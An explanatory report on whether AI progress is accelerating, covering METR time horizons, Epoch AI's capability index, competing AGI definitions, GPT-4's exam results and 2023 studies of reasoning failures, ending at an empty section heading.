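# Is AI progress accelerating, and how quickly could it produce general intelligence?

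## What does it mean for AI progress to accelerate, and what counts as general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, rather than only at one task such as playing chess or recognising faces. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a model that could write code, pass exams and converse on almost any subject, and the question of when AGI might arrive no longer seemed remote. Many people argued that AI progress was accelerating, that tools and greater autonomy would compound the gains, and that general intelligence might therefore arrive suddenly. Testing those claims requires distinguishing fast progress from accelerating progress and defining the threshold for general intelligence.

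### The basic terms

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more of it, a fragment at a time. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A later stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. This method produced reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Its scaffold is the ordinary software that supplies the loop, the tools and the memory.

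In this report, capability means what a system can do, as shown by its success on defined tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. The research group Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks stay useful for one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum. Two measures are designed to stay useful for longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the testing organisation METR, introduced the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks.

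### Level, speed and acceleration

An AI system's level is how capable it is at one moment. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds in 2019 and that OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. Speed is how fast the level rises, and over those six years the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Progress accelerates when that speed increases.

Estimates of AI's capability level can change greatly with almost no change in the estimated speed of progress. When Kwa and colleagues required an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the time horizons shrank to between a quarter and a sixth of their former length, but the doubling time hardly changed (204 days against 207). So showing that a headline horizon is far too generous doesn't necessarily undermine the trend.

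The arithmetic is simple enough to write out. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T), which gives log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/T.

The second form is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. On ordinary graph paper, the same growth curves upward more and more steeply. A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months gains one hour in the first seven months, two in the next seven, then four, then eight. The growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady exponential growth is fast and can have dramatic consequences, but it is not acceleration in the sense used here, because the doubling time never changes.

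Acceleration means that T falls and the line bends upward. A doubling every 7 months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, while a doubling every 130 days multiplies it by about 7. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and 49 hours at the faster one. These rates are based on METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which estimates a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period from 2019 and 131 days for models released since 2023.

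The formula also shows how an error in the level of the trend changes its predicted dates. If every measured horizon is ten times too long, the error equals 3.3 doublings, so the trend reaches any milestone 23 months later at the slower rate, or 14 months later at the faster one. That delay matters to anyone planning around a date, but the error doesn't change the slope.

A single speedup is also different from continuing acceleration. If the doubling time drops from seven months to 130 days and then stays there, progress is still exponential, at a faster but steady rate. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at seven months, the doubling times are 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. No physical process follows such a curve to its end, but it is the mathematical form of the claim that AI progress feeds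 on itself, which needs much stronger evidence than a single drop in the doubling time.

### Why the answer depends on the scale

All of this takes for granted that the logarithm of the time horizon is the right thing to plot. Three models from METR's updated measurements show how much hangs on that. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes; o3, from April 2025, had 121 minutes; Claude Opus 4.5, which the company Anthropic released in November 2025, had 320. Counted in minutes, the horizon grew by about 5 a month between GPT-4 and o3 and by about 27 a month between o3 and Opus 4.5, which looks like a nearly sixfold acceleration. Counted in doublings, it took 150 days per doubling in the earlier stretch and 158 in the later one, which is no acceleration at all. (The figures are rough, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes.)

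On Epoch AI's index, the ECI, the same three models score 126, 147 and 150, so the pace falls from about 10 points a year to about 5. That fall depends partly on the choice of the last model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out six days before Opus 4.5 and scored 153, and using it instead keeps the pace at about 10. The ECI therefore looks much more like the logarithm of the time horizon than like the horizon in minutes. Epoch AI noted this when it launched the index, when a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same progress can thus appear as a straight line on one chart and a steepening curve on another because the vertical axes differ.

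Measuring the speed of AI progress requires an interval scale, meaning one on which equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, but the Mohs scale of mineral hardness only ranks minerals. It correctly places topaz (8) below corundum (9) and corundum below diamond (10), yet the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is far larger than the difference between topaz and corundum. Every available measure of AI capability may have the same problem, and there may be no true scale of capability to find.

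The suspicion is easiest to see with a plain benchmark score. A rise from 40% to 50% may reflect a small gain in ability if many questions sit at about that difficulty, or a large one if few do. In symbols, let c be true capability and let the measured score be x = f(c), where f is some rising function that nobody knows. The acceleration of the score is then

x″ = f″(c) × (c′)² + f′(c) × c″.

Its first term depends only on the curvature of f. A score can therefore speed up while capability rises steadily, or the reverse.

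More elaborate measures have the same problem. Epoch AI holds that the ECI is linear, so a move from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But the spacing of the points comes from an assumed S-shaped curve that links ability to score, with the same basic shape for every benchmark. The data do not require this assumption. People also write new benchmarks to tell the newest models apart, so if recent benchmarks separate models more finely than old ones did, a modest gain in ability can register as a big jump in the index.

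The time horizon is measured in the minutes that tasks take people. This looks like a safer scale, because minutes have a true zero and two hours is twice one hour, but a doubled horizon need not mean doubled ability. The time a person needs tends to climb steeply as a problem gets harder for that person, from seconds to weeks, so a steady rise in an AI's ability could appear as an exponential rise in its horizon. The horizon also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on one set of real software fixes. Reading minutes directly as ability would also imply that the seven months between o3 and Opus 4.5 added more ability (199 minutes) than all of computing up to o3 (121 minutes), which hardly anybody believes.

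A defender of the time horizon can answer that employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours are the natural unit for an AI's usefulness, whether or not they measure its intelligence. This seems fair, but it changes the question from how able AI is to what its work is worth. Finishing eight-hour test problems half the time is also not the same as doing a day's work.

The objection rules out statements such as "this model is twice as capable as that one", and with them any claim that capability as such is accelerating or slowing down. Models can still be ranked, because a rising function preserves order. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 on the time horizon, on the ECI and on every serious test of general ability. Trends on one fixed measure can also be compared, as long as the claim is only about that measure. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models,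 against 6 points a year among other models. That is more than twice as fast, though nobody can say how much capability a point represents.

The measure has to be fixed because changing the tasks can change the estimated rate of progress even when the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for old versions of GPT-4 dropped and the estimate for GPT-5 rose.

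Agreement among independent measures is stronger evidence than any one of them, because a distortion peculiar to one test should not appear at the same date in another. But these measures may not be fully independent. Newer benchmarks lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, METR's longer tasks require much the same skills, and developers trained reasoning models for exactly these skills. The measures could therefore agree because they share the same distortion.

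The question of when an AI will first do a defined task as well as a skilled person has an answer even if nobody has an interval scale to measure how much more ability that would take. The same is true of when general intelligence will arrive, as long as someone has defined the task it must do.

### Competing definitions of general intelligence

OpenAI's charter sets a demanding test for AGI, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as systems "generally smarter than humans". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

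Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that set out the "Levels of AGI", write that the economic definition offers a usable measure but has two faults. Some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear price. The definition also seems to require that people deploy the system, so a law or public refusal could delay "AGI" without changing what the system can do. Their own scheme requires only demonstrated ability, leaves out physical tasks, and grades systems by breadth and depth. An "Emerging" AGI equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human over a wide range of tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

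In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) applies the same label to systems of about 2024. The scheme's weak point is the word "most", because Morris and colleagues supply no benchmark and decline to specify what share of tasks a system must pass, beyond a guess that it will be very high but below 100%. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) begins to fill this gap by proposing a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

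Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI once it at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They score systems on ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

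| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

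The rows are more informative than the total. Ten of the 30 points gained came from images and sound, which the scored version of GPT-4 could not handle at all. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories, such as remembering on Friday something it learned on Monday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and zero on this ability would have a kind of amnesia, and they concede that other weights would be reasonable. Equal gains in the percentage also don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability, so the two totals can't be used to calculate when a model will reach 100%.

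*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, credits the ten-part definition with using a structure that psychologists had already fixed, so a system cannot pass by excelling at a few convenient parts. The paper also finds it unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted should count. As of August 2026, the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for the much stronger models of 2026.

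GPT-4 counts as AGI under some definitions and falls far short under others. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that models of its generation were already AGI, because what mattered was generality and the models were general. Such models were at the lowest level of AGI on the levels scheme. GPT-4 scored only about a quarter of the marks on the psychological battery, and it clearly did not meet OpenAI's threshold of outperforming humans at most paid work. Morris and colleagues place that threshold at their "Exceptional" level, three levels above Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard.

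A future system could meet one definition of general intelligence but not the other. For example, an agent might do most office work better than the people now paid for it, yet learn nothing from one job to the next and rely on written notes and a very long working memory. It might well satisfy OpenAI's charter, at least if physical work does not count, but it could score no more than 90% under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, who regard such workarounds as masking a missing ability. A system that scored 100% would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult, but it might still fall short of the charter, because such an adult cannot outperform surgeons, tax lawyers and chip designers at their own trades.

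Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and from "Recursive AI", which could do all of AI research and development without human help. Either might come before or after AGI. A system could therefore greatly speed up AI research and still not count as AGI because it fails memory tests that schoolchildren pass.

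## Was AI progress accelerating in 2023?

Neither the time horizon nor the ECI existed in 2023. People who thought AI was speeding up relied on exam results, demonstrations and how soon one famous system had followed another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. The very large improvement between the two models seemed to have taken four months because OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, until November 2022.

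### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on exams meant for people. OpenAI did no special training for these exams. Some of the questions were in GPT-4's training data, so the company also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

| Exam (percentile among human candidates) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
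| LSAT, for entry to law school | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Quantitative, for graduate study | 147 of 170 (25th) | 163 of 170 (80th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC, advanced school mathematics | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
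| Codeforces, programming contests | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

The gains were large but very uneven. GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor on the exams in English and writing, stayed near the bottom in contest programming, and did slightly worse on one mathematics contest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0% to 86.4%. OpenAI also showed people unlabelled answers from both models to about 5,000 real prompts. They preferred GPT-4's answer 70% of the time, a clear win but a less dramatic one than its improvement on the bar exam.

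GPT-4's bar exam result got most of the publicity, but its reported percentile, about the 90th, was wrong, or at least very generous. OpenAI cited no source for it. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could get close to the 90th percentile only by using score charts from February sittings in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The same score of 298 was at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it was between the 45th and 48th percentiles, and GPT-4's essays were at only the 15th. Martínez also doubted the essay marks because the graders had no official rubric and no training in marking this exam. Martínez did replicate the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 answering 75.6% of the questions correctly, against 75.7% originally.

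The improvement over GPT-3.5 is still large after this correction. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, and the gain falls from 80 percentile points to 60.

But no regrading of these exams could show that progress was accelerating. Two models give one difference and therefore one speed, and it takes at least three to show that the speed has changed. The technical report also contains some evidence that GPT-4 was no break with the past. Shortly after training began, OpenAI's engineers predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with the formula

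L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute they used. They fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4 landed on it. They also predicted its success on most problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. These predictions were good too, although GPT-4 fell short on the easiest group of problems.

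GPT-4 performed about as well as OpenAI expected given the compute used, at least on the measures the company tried to predict. It still looked like a leap for the time that had passed since earlier models, presumably because OpenAI had used far more compute on it. The company kept the amount secret.

### "Sparks" and the argument from rapid progress

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper arguing that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of AGI. According to a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times in 2023, the researchers spent several months giving an early version of GPT-4 tasks that seemed to need understanding, and they judged the answers themselves. When they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, the model suggested spreading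 the eggs over the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and a program that draws a unicorn. They then deleted the code for the unicorn's horn and asked the model to restore it, which it did.

In the unicorn test, a model could have memorised a program that draws the animal, but to repair a damaged program it had to work out which lines drew which part. Still, the paper was a collection of striking cases, and the researchers conceded in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University saw this as a sign that companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that humanlike text was evidence of humanlike reasoning. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because Microsoft had used a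 version of GPT-4 that was never released, which the company described as more powerful than the public one.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The Sparks of AGI?*, raised what seems to me the more damaging objection.

OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not check whether it already contained the tasks or similar ones. Marcus added that the model had the same kinds of weaknesses as earlier models, such as inventing facts and planning poorly. Even if every demonstration was sound, demonstrations of a single model could not show how fast AI was progressing.

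Days after "Sparks" appeared, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The signatories cited "Sparks" and OpenAI's technical report as evidence that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and described "an out-of-control race" between laboratories. They did not measure the pace of progress or say that it was increasing. They argued that companies were developing AI faster than anyone could plan for, which can be true even when the pace is steady.

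Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and their colleagues quantified the pace of progress in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper first circulated in October 2023. In the version published in *Science* in May 2024, they reported that each year investment in training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Combined, these rates increase the effective compute behind the best models roughly tenfold each year. They added that technology companies had enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would pay for another four to six years of tripling.

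This is a strong case for fast progress but not for acceleration, because the tenfold growth is steady and these figures measure what goes into AI rather than what comes out. Only one sentence in Bengio and colleagues' account of progress directly concerns acceleration: "Progress in AI also enables faster AI progress." They supported it by pointing out that AI already helped people with programming, data collection and chip design, but they did not estimate how much time this saved.

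### The experiments on reasoning failures

Sceptics ran their own experiments, which were much more careful than the demonstrations in "Sparks". They suspected that language models did well on exams because the internet is full of similar questions, and that the models would do badly where memory was little help.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with problems, such as long multiplication, that a person solves by repeating a few simple steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew longer. To find out whether the model had just seen too few examples, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger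 ones. Training it on step-by-step solutions produced the same pattern, as did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

They then looked at which digits the models got right. For each digit Y of the answer and each set X of digits in the question, they calculated

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. A value of 1 means that X settles the matter. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers: 437 × 286 = 124,982 ends in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. The models often got such digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts from question to answer instead of the procedure for multiplying.

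Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors in long problems must compound. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε and never notices a mistake, its chance of finishing n steps correctly is (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1%, it completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. This looked like a serious obstacle to AI systems that would work alone for hours. But under the same formula, success falls to 50% at about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. If the error rate kept halving at regular intervals, the time horizon would grow exponentially.

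The second experiment tested facts rather than procedures. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one stating that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it did so 0% of the time, and it rated the correct name as no more likely than a random one. More data and larger models didn't help.

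GPT-4 seemed to have the same problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which facts were in GPT-4's training data and in which order, and the company may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. The failure was also narrower than its name suggests, since a model can easily infer that B is A when "A is B" appears in its prompt.

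*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing general ability. The study changed one rule in each of 11 tasks that models did well. One altered task was addition in base 9, where 27 + 45 = 73 because 7 + 5 is one nine and three ones. Others were programming in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models also answered simple questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9, to check that they had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. In arithmetic, some scores in the study fell from near-perfect to near-zero.

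The results suggest that the models relied on memory. They added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary arithmetic but much rarer in print. Wu and colleagues accepted that some of the altered tasks might simply be harder, and people would also slow down in base 9. But when they included up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, the gap in arithmetic narrowed without closing.

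But Wu and colleagues also found that the models did better than chance on most altered tasks, and that the models that were strongest on the ordinary versions tended to be strongest on the altered ones. A gain on a familiar test was therefore partly a gain in a more general ability, and they explicitly warned against dismissing ordinary benchmarks. They concluded that the same model both reasons and recites.

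### What became of these failures

The reversal curse depends on how developers train a model. Within two months, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a task where Llama, which learns only by predicting the next word, scored 0%. A modified training method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues used every training text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and similar phrases intact. This gave far better results on reversal tasks. They also explained that more data alone would not cure the problem, because most facts are rare and even the whole internet may state them in only one order. Companies such as OpenAI keep their training methods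 secret, so it is hard to know whether they used such a remedy on their newer models or just trained them on more facts stated in both orders.

The later evidence on the other two failures is less direct, but it also suggests improvement. On the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 in mathematics and in on-the-spot reasoning, which is close to what Wu and colleagues tested. That doesn't prove that a newer model can multiply long numbers without a calculator, or that it does as well in base 9 as in base 10.

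The prediction about compounding errors has held up worst. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that its tasks can no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models have become too capable for them. Software tasks of that length involve long chains of interdependent steps. Either the error rate per step has fallen enormously or models now catch many of their own mistakes, and probably both. Dziri and colleagues described a real weakness of the models of 2023, but it was not a permanent limit.

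### Later measurements of the same months

The sceptics' experiments and the believers' exams both measured how capable AI was in 2023. Researchers could measure how fast it was improving only later, by running old and new models through the same tests. METR has published time horizons for three OpenAI models that span the period, on both its original and revised sets of tasks.

| Model | Release | Original tasks (minutes) | Revised tasks (minutes) |
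|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 6 |

On the revised tasks, the horizon hardly changed between March and November 2023. At its long-run pace, it would have reached about 8 minutes by November and about 15 minutes by May 2024. On the original tasks, it rose by more than half between March and November, so "flat" is too strong a word for those eight months. Over the full 14 months from March 2023 to May 2024, the horizon grew by almost the same amount on both sets of tasks, about 70%, which corresponds to a doubling time of roughly 18 months.

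That is much slower than the pace between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about one doubling every seven months. If anything, progress in completing tasks autonomously slowed in the year after GPT-4.

Epoch AI's index shows a similar pattern across a broader range of abilities. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year after its release, longer than any model since. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 8-point rate is the slope of a line fitted through both sudden jumps and flat periods, so it is consistent with a year in which no model overtook GPT-4. Progress would have seemed to stall over the ten months before February 2024, even though the top score had jumped in March 2023.

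The year 2023 began with a large step, and the frontier then moved slowly for about a year. Overall, progress was fast but not measurably accelerating. The acceleration people thought they saw came later. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 on its own index and October 2024 on METR's time horizon, and links it to the rise of reasoning models. The sceptics were therefore closer to the truth about 2023, but anyone who expected the slow pace to continue would soon have been badly wrong.

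These estimates rest on very few models. METR's revised set covers 14, and its interval is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 1.6 to 7.5 minutes for the November version. Taken separately, the two intervals are consistent with either a doubling or a decline between March and November. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that, because both models attempted the same tasks and an unlucky choice of tasks would affect them alike. However, METR ran the revised tests of the two GPT-4 versions on different software, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on the newer system. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the apparent size of the step to GPT-4 depends on those scores.

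METR also built its tasks after the fact, to track software agents that were improving quickly. A model with a horizon of a few minutes therefore succeeds mainly on the shortest tasks, and small changes there greatly affect its estimated horizon. The revision alone cut the estimate for the November version by 57%. The horizon also would not reflect other kinds of progress, such as better writing or lower prices.

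Finally, release dates are a poor guide to when the work happened. Microsoft's researchers were experimenting with GPT-4 in 2022, months before its public release. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, but OpenAI must have begun the research behind them well before that, quite possibly during the months when the published record looks flat.

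## How fast has AI improved since 2024?

AI has improved faster since 2024 than in the years before, at least in programming and mathematics. It is harder to tell whether the pace rose once and then held steady or is still rising. By mid-2026, the best models had become too capable for the tests that might have settled the question.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish the task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. Lengths range from about a second to more than 20 hours, and a program can check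 every result.

METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. METR tries scaffolds on a small practice set, picks one that suits the model and launches about six separate runs of every task in the main set. Each run passes or fails. The horizon is based only on how long the tasks take people, and an agent that completes a two-hour task is usually several times faster than a person. METR's long tasks resemble debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour problems would not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time.

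The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note from METR (2026), gives the formula as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and the function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR chooses h and β separately for each model, so as to make the observed results as likely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

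p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, and the resulting curve predicts that the model completes 98% of one-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can therefore still fail a third of the tasks that take a person four hours.

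The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to four

Kwa and colleagues used METR's original tasks to estimate the seven-month doubling time they reported in March 2025. In January 2026, METR revised the task set, adding 73 tasks, dropping 15 and raising the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The revision changed the estimates as follows, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

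| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the revised figure for the whole period still uses their old scores. The intervals come from randomly resampling the tasks and runs many times, so they show how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR included. The revised interval for models since 2023 lies just below the original interval for the whole period, which is decent evidence of acceleration on this measure.

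The last column does not show that the pace is still rising, though, because the three periods overlap and the last begins during the lull that followed GPT-4. A doubling time of 89 days would multiply the horizon by 17 every year, but some of that speed is recovery from the slow start. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 121 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 78 days on average. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 158 days. Growth was therefore fastest in the year when the first reasoning models appeared, although comparisons between two models are noisy.

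In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used the original tasks to estimate a doubling time of around 135 days in the first part of 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He judged that progress had sped up somewhat, but not much, and that several much larger training runs had not produced a very large jump.

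Part of the rapid growth in 2024 may also have come from AIs crossing a range of time horizons where gains are easier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, while the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

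GPT-4o was inside that easy stretch and o3 was well beyond it, so the difference in their time horizons probably exaggerates the improvement between them. But horizons also grew quickly beyond the easy stretch, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. The easy stretch can therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration, but probably not all of it.

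### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

Few models have been tested on all the benchmarks used in the ECI, so Epoch AI estimates the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. It uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams.

Epoch AI gives the formula for an index of mathematical ability that it built in the same way:

P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)).

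In this formula, θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions.

Suppose an old test and a new test both have a = 1. Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the old test, which puts it one unit above A, because σ(1) is 0.73. B scores 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's ability. Model C takes only the new test and scores 50%, so it is two units above A, even though A and C never took the same test.

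This method can spread errors from one test to another. If B had seen the old test's answers during training, its score on that test would be too high. The new test would then look harder than it is, and C would look more capable than it is. With dozens of benchmarks and many models, one such error matters less than it does in this example.

The predictions depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so Epoch AI can choose any zero point and unit size. On the mathematics index, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to match the ECI.

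### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

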